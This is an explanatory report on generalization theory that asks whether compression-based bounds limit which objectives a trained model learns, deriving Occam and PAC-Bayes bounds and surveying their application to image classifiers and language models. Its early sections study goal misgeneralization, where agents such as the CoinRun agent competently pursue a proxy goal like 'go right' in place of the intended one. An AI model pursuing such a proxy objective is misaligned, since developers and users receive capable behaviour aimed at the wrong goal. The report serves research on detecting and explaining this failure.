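# Do compression-based generalization bounds constrain which goals a trained model acquires?

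## The question and the terms it needs

A generalization bound is a proved limit, holding with a stated probability, on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. Compression-based bounds tie that limit to the length of the model's description. If a model fits its training data well and can be specified in few bits, it will also do well, on average, on new data from the same source. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the simplest of these bounds to 1984 and notes that related ones now give informative guarantees for networks with billions of parameters.

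People who worry about what AI systems will do outside the laboratory usually want a different assurance. They want to know what a system will pursue when its circumstances no longer resemble its training, and in particular whether it has learned the objective its developers intended or another that fit the training data equally well. The question is whether a compression bound helps with that. Someone might hope so because both problems are called generalization and discussions of both involve a preference for simple solutions. But the shared name also makes the two problems easy to confuse, so the terms need careful definition.

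### Errors on old data and on new data

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) uses the example of a conservation project that puts an underwater camera in a narrow strait of a coastal river to photograph whatever swims past. Someone labels each picture from several days as showing a European seabass or not. A learning algorithm then uses the labeled pictures to produce a classifier, a rule that takes two measurements of a picture (the relative size of its main object and its average brightness) and returns "seabass" or "no seabass".

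The classifier's *training error* is the share of those marked pictures that it gets wrong. Its *true error*, which the literature mostly calls true risk, is the probability that it gets a new picture from the camera wrong. The people running the project care about true error but can calculate only training error. The difference between the two is the *generalization gap*. If a classifier errs on 2% of its training pictures and would err on 5% of all the pictures the camera might take, the gap is three percentage points.

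To estimate true error, people usually hold back some marked pictures from the algorithm and count its mistakes on those. This estimate is the *test error*. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, warn that people who treat it as the true error can miss the noise in a test set, the effects of using the same data repeatedly, and changes in where the data come from. If a team tries fifty classifiers and keeps the one that does best on the same held-back pictures, its score will tend to make it look more accurate than it is.

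When a model's answers are not simply right or wrong, theorists average a *loss*, a number that is larger the worse a prediction is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) show in *Alignment via Generalization* that the loss can measure how low a probability a language model assigned to the text it had to predict, or be the negative of the reward an agent earns on a task. A game-playing agent therefore also has a training error, which is its average loss on the levels it practised on, and a true error, which is its average loss over all the levels the same generator could produce.

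True error is a probability, so it has to be defined over some distribution of examples. The standard theory assumes that examples are *i.i.d.* ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that every example, in training and afterwards, is drawn independently from the same unchanging distribution. If we pick a single classifier before seeing the data, the law of large numbers implies that its error rate on a sample approaches its true error as the sample grows. But a learning algorithm picks its classifier after seeing the data, from many candidates, and some of them will look good by luck. A useful bound therefore has to cover all the candidates at once. Sterkenburg calls this kind of guarantee a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" bound, which says that training error is, with high probability, close to true error.

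That "high probability" is over the random draw of the sample. Before anyone collects data, a misleading sample is unlikely. Sterkenburg cautions that it takes a further step of reasoning to conclude that the classifier trained on a particular sample probably has a low true error.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the source of a model's training data and the source of the data it receives in use. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector trained only on cows in grassy fields, which may rely on the grass and so miss cows standing on sand. This is a *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this type of shift in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*.

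Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the assumption of a common source as a contract that deployment often breaks, and writes the consequence as an equation. With $P$ for the training source, $Q$ for the source met in use, and $R$ for the true error of a model $f$,

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

The last term, $\Delta$, is the change in error that comes from changing sources. The equation is true by definition, since $\Delta$ is defined as whatever is left over, but it is useful because it shows where the classical bounds apply. They limit how far training error can lie from $R_P(f)$, but they don't limit $\Delta$ without an added assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says, in effect, that once training error is small, only the generalization gap is left to worry about. That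 is right when $Q$ equals $P$. When they differ, "true error" may no longer refer to one definite quantity, which Sterkenburg considers a threat to the definition itself.

### Objectives that agree in training

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end. On these levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either goal.

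In this report, objectives are *consistent* when they call for the same behaviour on all the training data. The *intended objective* is the one the developers wanted. A *proxy objective* is consistent with the intended one but calls for different behaviour after a distribution shift, as "go right" does on a level with the coin in the middle. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels "distinguishing" if the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour on them, and "non-distinguishing" otherwise. Real cases often fit these definitions less neatly than the coin game does, and Langosco and colleagues require only that the proxy correlate with the intended objective in training.

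Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on the test data. Which setting training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values, and also on *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a training procedure favour some models over others that fit the data equally well. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, because complex environments contain many proxies. They expect training to find a proxy more easily if the proxy uses simpler features than the intended objective or gives reward more often.

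### Goal misgeneralization

The name for the bad outcome is *goal misgeneralization*, and there are two published definitions of it.

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize some reward other than the one it had in training. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's trajectory $\tau$, the record of what it did in the new environment. In the first, the agent is goal-directed, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the average probability of the trajectory across possible reward functions, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. In the second, the agent is a "device", a policy that isn't optimizing anything, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is the same kind of average across devices. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low and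 that $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the agent's trajectories.

Shah and colleagues start from capabilities instead. Under their definition, which they admit is provisional, a model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, gets it to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view what it does without any tuning as doing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

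This definition applies to any learning system, whereas the earlier one requires reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It is also stricter in one respect. An agent might run skilfully to the right but be unable to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Under the earlier definition, this could count as goal misgeneralization, since the agent is goal-directed and earns little reward. Under this one, it would count only if light tuning could get the agent to fetch the coin; otherwise its failure is one of capability.

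Both definitions depend only on the model's behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that a model need not represent a goal internally or "desire" anything, and that several goals may be consistent with what it does in a given setting. Calling something the objective a model "has learned" therefore describes its behaviour across some range of situations, and a wider range may require a different description.

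Both definitions exclude loss of capability. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization. It also leads to a lower reward, since an agent that stands still or wanders at random ends up with around zero. An experimenter cannot tell from low reward alone which failure has occurred, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also reports how its agents do on non-distinguishing levels and how much they would have earned if the proxy had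 been rewarded.

### Why short descriptions matter

A *description length* is the number of bits needed to specify a model under a code fixed before seeing the data; in practice, as Wilson notes, the size of the stored file will do. It matters to the theory because there are few short descriptions. There are only about a million strings of 20 bits, so at most about a million rules have descriptions of that length. A rule that errs 10% of the time has less than one chance in a billion of getting 200 random examples all right. The chance that any of a million such rules does so is still below one in a thousand. So if a 20-bit rule gets all 200 right, luck is a poor explanation. At 40 bits there are about a trillion candidates, so the same calculation no longer rules out luck. The bound is then *vacuous*, meaning that we know no more with it than without it. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style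 Bounds for Long Programs*, insists that the argument depends only on the number of candidate rules, not on their simplicity. A short list of long, complicated rules would work just as well, provided that nobody chose the list to suit the data.

### Two questions and three positions

The size of $\Delta$ in Zhao's equation describes how a model's error changes when the source of the data changes. Which of several consistent objectives the model has learned is a separate question, and answering either question can leave the other open. Suppose the coin stays at the right-hand end of every level and only the scenery changes. This is a distribution shift, but a coin-seeking agent and a right-going agent with the same skills would earn the same reward, so a small $\Delta$ doesn't help identify which objective an agent has learned. Similarly, an agent known to seek coins may still fall into an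 unfamiliar kind of pit. The two questions are connected on distinguishing levels, where the error after the shift depends on the objective.

Researchers are still studying whether knowing an agent's training pipeline is enough to predict what it will do in unfamiliar environments. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this question using agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 such environments.

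There are three positions on what compression bounds contribute. The first is that they provide no information about goals because, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put it, a guarantee of this general type concerns unseen examples under an unchanged loss and distribution, and does not by itself establish that a model with low expected loss achieves the true objective. The second is that the preference for simplicity behind the bounds also determines which objective a model learns. In the hopeful version, which Ge and colleagues propose for generalization as a whole, the model that behaves as people expect is typically the simplest of those that fit the training data. For the third, Bushnaq (2025) argues in *From SLT to AIT* that if a good predictor with a short description exists, the length of that description limits the extra error a Bayesian learner can accumulate over a whole sequence of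 predictions. On this argument, the limit also holds under distribution shift, because the proof assumes nothing about how the inputs arise.

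## How a compression bound is derived

The argument about 20-bit rules covered only rules that get every training example right. The general bound allows for training mistakes, and its proof uses one inequality from probability theory and some addition. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, calls it an Occam bound, after the maxim that simpler explanations are better. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove it as follows.

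### One model, chosen in advance

Let $h$ be a model, $R(h)$ its true error and $\hat R(h)$ its training error on $n$ examples. The loss on a single example lies in a range of width $\Delta$. If the loss just counts mistakes, it is 0 or 1 and $\Delta = 1$. (This $\Delta$ has nothing to do with the $\Delta_{P\to Q}$ in Zhao's equation.)

Suppose that someone picks $h$ before seeing any data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities, then gives, for any $t > 0$,

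$$\Pr\left[R(h) \ge \hat R(h) + t\right] \le e^{-2nt^2/\Delta^2}.$$

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) derives the bound from the exponential of the gap between true error and training error. When the examples are independent and the loss is bounded, this exponential has a small average, and because it is positive, it can only rarely be large. With 50,000 examples and $\Delta = 1$, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when $t$ is about 0.0055, so there is at most a 5% chance that the model's true error exceeds its training error by more than 0.55 percentage points.

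Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to a trained model, because the model depends on the training examples, so its losses on them aren't independent.

### All models at once

The bound therefore has to cover every candidate model. We give each model $h$ an allowance $t(h)$, and the bound fails for $h$ if its true error exceeds its training error by more than $t(h)$. By the *union bound*, the probability that this happens for at least one model is at most the sum of the probabilities for each model. If we accept a total failure probability of $\delta$, we can divide $\delta$ among the models and choose each allowance so that the model's failure probability is at most its share.

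With $M$ models, the simplest division gives each a share of $\delta/M$, and the allowance then depends on $\ln M$. Alquier attributes this term to having to learn which of the $M$ predictors is best. The term is far too large for neural networks, because a network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has $2^{32,000,000}$ possible settings.

A code lets us divide $\delta$ unequally. If $L(h)$ is the description length of $h$ in bits, we give $h$ the share $\delta \cdot 2^{-L(h)}$, so that each extra bit halves the share. Setting Hoeffding's failure probability equal to this share gives

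$$e^{-2n\,t(h)^2/\Delta^2} = \delta \cdot 2^{-L(h)},$$

and taking logarithms and solving for $t(h)$ gives

$$t(h) = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The shares must add up to no more than $\delta$, so the sum of $2^{-L(h)}$ over all models must be at most 1. This holds if no description is the beginning of another. Suppose we toss a fair coin until the tosses spell out some model's description. A particular description of $L$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-L}$, and no two descriptions can come up in the same run of tosses, so the probabilities sum to at most 1.

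An ordinary computer file doesn't have this property, because nothing in its bits marks where it ends. For a file of $C$ bits, Lotfi and colleagues add $2\ln C$ to the term $C \ln 2$ to account for the bits needed to mark the end. For a file of 1,000 bits, this is equivalent to about 20 extra bits.

The result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data, every model $h$ satisfies

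$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + t(h),$$

where $t(h)$ is the allowance from the formula above and acts as a penalty for long descriptions.

The inequality holds for every model at once, so it holds for the trained one no matter how it was found, whether by gradient descent, by random search, or by training a thousand models and keeping the best. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore train a large "teacher" without any limit on its size and then transfer its skill to a "student" with a very short description. Only the length of the student's description enters the bound. They also note that the loss in the bound need not be the one that training minimized.

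The same freedom limits what we can learn from the bound. Two models with the same training error and the same length have the same bound, and we can't use the proof to predict which of them training will produce.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 1,000-bit description and 50,000 training examples, the loss counts mistakes, and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $L\ln 2$ is about 693.1 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.0. Dividing their sum by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.083. If the model errs on 2% of its training examples, its true error is at most about 10.3%, with 95% confidence.

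The penalty, in percentage points, changes as follows with the length of the description and the number of examples:

| Description length | 5,000 examples | 50,000 examples | 500,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 8.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 bits | 26.4 | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 bits | 83.3 | 26.3 | 8.3 |
| 100,000 bits | over 100 | 83.3 | 26.3 |

The penalty depends almost entirely on the ratio of description length in bits to number of training examples. Because it grows with the square root of that ratio, halving it takes four times the data or a description a quarter as long. The bound is certainly vacuous once the description exceeds about 2.9 bits per training example, or about 18 kilobytes for 50,000 examples.

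Higher confidence, by contrast, adds little to the penalty. Lowering $\delta$ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the penalty for the 1,000-bit model only from 8.3 to 8.4 points.

### The PAC-Bayes form

The code-length bound applies to single models from a list. But neural networks usually have many neighbouring parameter settings that work about equally well, so specifying one of them exactly uses more bits than necessary. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this by applying to a distribution over models.

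Let $\pi$ be the prior, a set of weights on models fixed before seeing the data, and let $\rho$ be a distribution over models chosen after seeing them, usually called the posterior. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\left[\ln\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two are equal and grows as $\rho$ concentrates on models to which $\pi$ gave little weight. For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard version of McAllester's theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $\rho$ satisfies

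$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}[\hat R(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(n/\delta) + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

To recover the code-length bound, let $\pi(h) = 2^{-L(h)}$ and let $\rho$ put all its weight on one model $h^*$. The divergence is then $\ln(1/\pi(h^*))$, which is $L(h^*)\ln 2$. The remaining terms differ slightly, so the penalty in the worked example is 8.4 points instead of 8.3. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) prove this special case and note that a weighted union bound would also give it.

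Spreading $\rho$ over several models saves bits. Suppose that 1,024 models, each with a 1,000-bit description, do equally well in training, and that $\rho$ picks among them at random. The divergence is then 990 bits, because we no longer need the 10 bits that single out one of the 1,024 models. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, describe this as getting bits back for not caring which model we end up with.

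The bound also has tighter versions for models with low training error. McAllester proves one in which the penalty for a model with no training mistakes shrinks in proportion to $L/n$ instead of $\sqrt{L/n}$. If the 1,000-bit model made no mistakes on its 50,000 examples, this version would limit its true error to about 2.8%.

### What the proof assumes

The bound assumes that the examples are independent and come from one source. Hoeffding's inequality requires the independence. Suppose the underwater camera took 50,000 pictures of only 500 fish, with a hundred near-identical frames of each. The effective value of $n$ would be closer to 500, and the penalty for the 1,000-bit model would be about 83 points instead of 8. For text, where neighbouring words depend on each other, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) treat a whole document as one example. If new data come from the same source as the training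 examples, $R(h)$ is also the error on new data. Otherwise, the term $\Delta_{P\to Q}$ from Zhao's equation has to be added.

**A bounded loss.** The width $\Delta$ of the loss range enters the bound through the same inequality. Without a limit on the loss, a rare but huge loss could dominate the true average without appearing in the sample. For example, a loss of one million on one example in a million adds 1 to the average, but a sample of 50,000 examples has about a 95% chance of containing no such case. McAllester caps the loss at a chosen maximum, so the guarantee applies to the capped loss.

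**The code must be fixed before seeing the data**, because the division of $\delta$ depends on it. Someone who wrote the code after training could give the trained model a one-bit description and wrongly claim a penalty of 0.6 points, whatever the model. A poor code is still valid, but it gives longer descriptions and a weaker bound. McAllester stresses that the theorem assumes no relation between the prior and the process that generates the examples.

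The code may also draw on anything that doesn't depend on the training data. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, give the example of a network's random starting parameters. If the encoder and decoder both have these, the description only has to record how training changed them. The description must also include any choices made after seeing the data, such as how coarsely to round the parameters. In Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 method, these choices add only a few bits.

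The description length, training error and true error in the bound are all for the same model. In practice, people get short descriptions by changing the network, for instance by deleting or rounding parameters, so the guarantee applies to the changed network. Arora and colleagues say this about their own theorem. Similarly, a PAC-Bayes bound with a spread-out $\rho$ applies to the average error of randomly perturbed networks, which may differ from the error of the network someone plans to use.

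Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, call this a major drawback and show one way to transfer the guarantee to the original network. They require a randomized compression method that, on any given input, nearly preserves the network's output with high probability. If the original network classifies most training examples by a clear margin, small changes in its output won't alter those answers. The compressed and original outputs are equally likely to stay close on new examples. Their bound contains an unspecified constant, though, so it doesn't directly give a percentage. Later work on bounds for unmodified trained networks includes *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025).

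### How the bounds stopped being vacuous

None of this mathematics was new when deep learning became popular, but it seemed useless for large networks. Classical theory measured how much an architecture could express, typically by its *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the architecture can label in every possible way. For neural networks, this number is usually at least as large as the number of parameters. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) studied networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters and only 55,000 training images. The tightest known upper limits on their VC dimensions ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

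A naive code does no better. It writes out all 471,000 parameters at 32 bits each, which takes about 15 million bits and gives a penalty of roughly 975 percentage points.

Earlier experiments also gave reason to think that no bound based on the architecture alone could work. They showed that standard networks can fit training data with random labels, even though they then cannot do better than chance on test data. A useful bound therefore has to distinguish the network that training produced from others with the same architecture. Many researchers proposed such bounds, but Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) observed that most were vacuous when evaluated numerically.

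Dziugaite and Roy got a PAC-Bayes bound on error below 100% by optimizing the bound itself. They first trained a network normally to tell MNIST images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from images of 5 to 9. Then they placed a probability distribution around the trained parameters and used gradient descent to adjust its centre and width, trading training error against the KL divergence from a prior centred on the random starting parameters.

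The resulting bounds on error were between 16% and 22%, while the error on held-out images was about 3%. The divergence was about 7,400 bits for the network with 471,000 parameters. For a network of nearly the same size trained on random labels, it was about 290,000 bits, and the bound was vacuous. So the bound distinguished a network that had learned something general from one that had memorized, although it was several times higher than the first network's held-out error.

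Arora and colleagues looked for properties that make trained networks compressible. They injected noise into single layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, and found that the later layers damped it, so replacing a layer with a rougher version has little effect on the output. By their estimate, which ignores constants and some other factors, most of the later layers needed only 1% to 3% of their parameters, though some early layers didn't compress at all. Their bound improved by orders of magnitude on earlier ones, the best of which was about $10^{15}$, but Zhou and colleagues still list it as vacuous for MNIST and for ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories).

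Zhou and colleagues compressed networks with existing engineering tools and put the measured size into the bound. In LeNet-5, they deleted all but 1.5% of the parameters and rounded the rest to 16 possible values. This gave an effective size of 6.23 kilobytes and an error bound of 46% for recognizing all ten MNIST digits, compared with 90% error for random guessing. On ImageNet, they reached 350 kilobytes and an error bound of 96.5%. This was the first non-vacuous bound at that scale, though it was only slightly below the 99.9% error of random guessing. The compressed network's actual error on its training images was about 35%.

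In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues changed the training method so that short descriptions came out of it. Instead of adjusting all $D$ parameters freely, they wrote them as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $w$ is a much shorter list of numbers. Only $w$ has to go into the description, after rounding and a final round of file compression. Because $\theta_0$ and $P$ come from a random generator independent of the data, they cost nothing. The compressed LeNet-5 shrank to 0.38 kilobytes, about 3,000 bits, and its MNIST bound fell from 46% to 11.6%. The bound for ImageNet fell only to about 94%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the bound was 58.2%, and with shuffled labels it was vacuous at every level of compression they tried.

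They also obtained much lower bounds, such as 16.6% for CIFAR-10, by first training on part of the data and then describing the final model relative to that partly trained one. This is valid if the bound uses only the remaining examples. But they found that nearly all the learning then happened in the first stage, which the bound does not explain. The second stage amounted to checking a finished model on held-out data.

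*Position* (2025), a position paper on generalization measures, questions whether even the stricter 2022 bounds explain why the original networks generalize. It argues that a tight bound may reflect the quality of the compression scheme. It also objects that the KL term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, when a good measure should reflect how the difficulty of learning changes with more data. The flat term doesn't weaken the guarantee, since the penalty still falls as $n$ rises. The objection about compression schemes is harder to answer. Between 2018 and 2022, the MNIST bound for the same architecture fell by three quarters because people found a better way to compress the network. Any measured compressed length is only an upper limit on the shortest possible length, so a weak bound may mean that the network is complicated or that nobody has yet found a good code for it.

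*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes a model by the choices that guided its training instead of by its parameters. The length of the code therefore does not depend on the parameter count, and the method gives the tightest bounds so far for language models with billions of parameters.

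## What has been certified for language models

Language models pose three problems for compression bounds. Neighbouring words aren't independent. The usual loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next word a probability arbitrarily close to zero. And language models have far more parameters than the image classifiers for which researchers first got useful bounds. Each way of dealing with these problems has changed what the guarantee covers.

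A language model reads text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2, or in nats (about 1.44 bits each) if it is natural. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, and any bound above that is vacuous.

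### Whole documents as examples

Lotfi and colleagues got the first non-vacuous bounds for language models by treating each document as one example and averaging the loss over its tokens. To cap the loss, they mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, which gets a small weight $\alpha$. The loss on a token then can't exceed $\log_2(V/\alpha)$, which is about 22 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary and $\alpha = 0.01$. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the cap but makes the predictions worse, so they pick the value that gives the best bound and include this choice in the model's description length.

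The training set, OpenWebText, has more than 9 billion tokens but far fewer documents, and here $n$ is the number of documents. The description therefore had to be extremely short. They combined the random-subspace method from their 2022 work with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which writes the change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. Changing a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix freely takes a million numbers, but two thin matrices of width 4 have only 8,000 entries between them. The combined method, SubLoRA, goes further and generates those entries from a still shorter list $w$:

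$$\theta = \theta_0 + \mathrm{LoRA}(Pw),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point and $P$ a fixed random matrix, as before.

For a compressed model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 124 million parameters, the bound on the loss was 12.12 bits per token, and the bound on the share of next tokens it gets wrong was 96.4%. These bounds are only a little better than guessing, but the bound on the loss for the same architecture trained normally was 70.76 bits per token. The compressed model performed worse on held-out text, with a loss of 10.53 bits per token against 4.35 for the normally trained model, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

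Even these weak bounds depended on structure in the text. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bound on next-token error became vacuous. Four larger architectures, with between 354 and 849 million parameters, all had slightly lower bounds on the loss than the smallest model.

### Single tokens as examples

Counting each document as one data point leaves most of the data unused, so Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) count each token instead in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Because tokens depend on the tokens before them, this required replacing Hoeffding's inequality with one that allows dependence.

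They use Azuma's inequality. Consider one position in the text and hold everything before it fixed. The model has an expected loss there, averaged over all the tokens that could come next, and an actual loss on the token that did. The difference between the two may be positive or negative, but it averages zero whatever the earlier text was. A gambler in a fair casino is in the same position. They may choose each bet in light of all the earlier ones, but their expected winnings are still zero, and if the bets have a maximum size, their total rarely strays far from zero. Mathematicians call such a running total a *martingale*. The differences over $m$ tokens cancel out about as well as independent ones would, and the union bound over models then works as usual. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ satisfies

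$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_h(X_i \mid x_{<i}) \,\middle|\, x_{<i}\right] \le \hat R(h) + \hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$, $P(h)$ is the prior weight of the model and $\hat\Delta$ is an average of the loss ranges at the different positions.

The sample size is now in the billions or trillions, but the bounded quantity has changed. It is now the expected loss when the contexts stay exactly as they were in the training data and only the next token is redrawn, rather than the expected loss on new text. If the data contain the words "The committee postponed its", the guarantee covers the other words that might have come next, such as "vote" or "meeting". As Lotfi and colleagues say, it doesn't cover a sentence whose opening never appears in the data.

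They argue that the quantity is still informative, because most contexts have many plausible continuations and a model can't predict redrawn tokens well just by memorizing the original ones. They also estimated the quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to draw the new tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly every measure of performance improves with size within one family of models, so almost any two will correlate strongly.

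With so many more examples, the description can be much longer, and rounding the weights of a finished model is enough compression. This rounding is called *quantization*. For LLaMA2 models with 2 bits per weight, evaluated on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens called Amber, the bounds were:

| Model | Loss, bits per token | Wrong next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 47.9% |
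| LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for models that people use and that write good text. The bounds get worse as models get larger, because a code that lists rounded weights grows in proportion to the number of weights. The LLaMA2 versions tuned for conversation also had worse bounds than the base versions. The bounds are on the loss for predicting Amber's text, and developers tune models for conversation with a different aim, so the worse bounds don't show that the tuning failed.

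### Bounds for compute-optimal models

A developer with a fixed computing budget has to divide it between a bigger model and more data. *Compute-optimal* training uses the division that gives the lowest loss, which is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) examines how the generalization gap changes as models grow at this ratio. It uses checkpoints from Pythia, an open family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with the weights rounded to 4 bits.

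Their main technical step is an inequality for martingales that takes into account how much the loss varies from token to token. Let $N$ be the number of parameters, $b$ the bits per parameter and $D$ the number of training tokens. The complexity of the model per token is then

$$\mathcal{C} \approx \frac{N}{D}\, b \ln 2,$$

and the bound, in nats per token, is

$$R \le \hat R + \mathcal{C}\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}} + \sqrt{2\mathcal{C}} + \text{(quantization gap)}.$$

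Here $\hat R$ is the training loss of the original model, and $R$ is the expected loss of the rounded model. The expectation is again over training contexts, and the rounded model's predictions are again mixed with uniform guessing. $\Sigma$ measures the variation in the loss, $\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}$ comes from the mixing, and the quantization gap is the training loss that rounding adds. In the earlier token bound, $\ln V$ was multiplied by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$, which is larger than $\mathcal{C}$ when $\mathcal{C}$ is well below 1.

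Finzi and colleagues give a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per parameter, where $\mathcal{C}$ is about 1/9 and the terms after the training loss add up to about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is roughly twice the training loss. Uniform guessing gives about 11 nats, so the bound is far from vacuous.

Both $\Sigma$ and the quantization gap shrank as the models grew, though they left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it didn't quantize properly. But the largest term, $\mathcal{C}\ln V$, stays constant if tokens per parameter and bits per parameter do. To show that it could fall, they estimated how much information a model takes in from its data, using the area between its loss curve during training and its final loss. That estimate grew only as about the square root of $N$. But it isn't a valid description length, because it doesn't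 provide a way to rebuild the model from that many bits.

### A code that retrains the model

Requential coding, by Qiu and colleagues, supplies a valid code with the same kind of slow growth. It records how to train the model again. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained "student", the same random seed and the same training rule. Only the sender has the "teacher", which typically has the same architecture and trains on real data. They then repeat four steps:

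1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. Because the random seed is shared, the sender and the receiver can produce the same series.
2. The sender accepts one candidate, using a rule that favours text to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. The rule makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution, even though the student generated it.
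3. The sender writes down the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The receiver regenerates that candidate from its number, and both copies of the student train on it, so they remain identical.

Meanwhile, the teacher takes another step on real data. At the end, the list of numbers fully describes the trained student, and the receiver never needs the teacher.

If $Q_t$ is the teacher's distribution at step $t$ and $P_t$ the student's, the number of the accepted candidate takes about $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)$ bits. Suppose the teacher would certainly produce one particular batch, to which the student gives a probability of one in eight. The batch will usually turn up within the first dozen or so candidates, and a number of that size takes about three bits plus a little overhead. If the two distributions are equal, the first candidate will do and the cost is a few bits at most. The whole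 description is therefore about

$$L \approx \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)$$

bits long. The number of parameters doesn't appear in this sum. A student with a billion parameters has a short description if its teacher was never far ahead of it, and a student that has learned almost nothing has a very short one. Randomness in the data doesn't lengthen the description either. An older method, *prequential coding*, transmits the actual training data, so a million random digits cost their full length although the model learns nothing from them.

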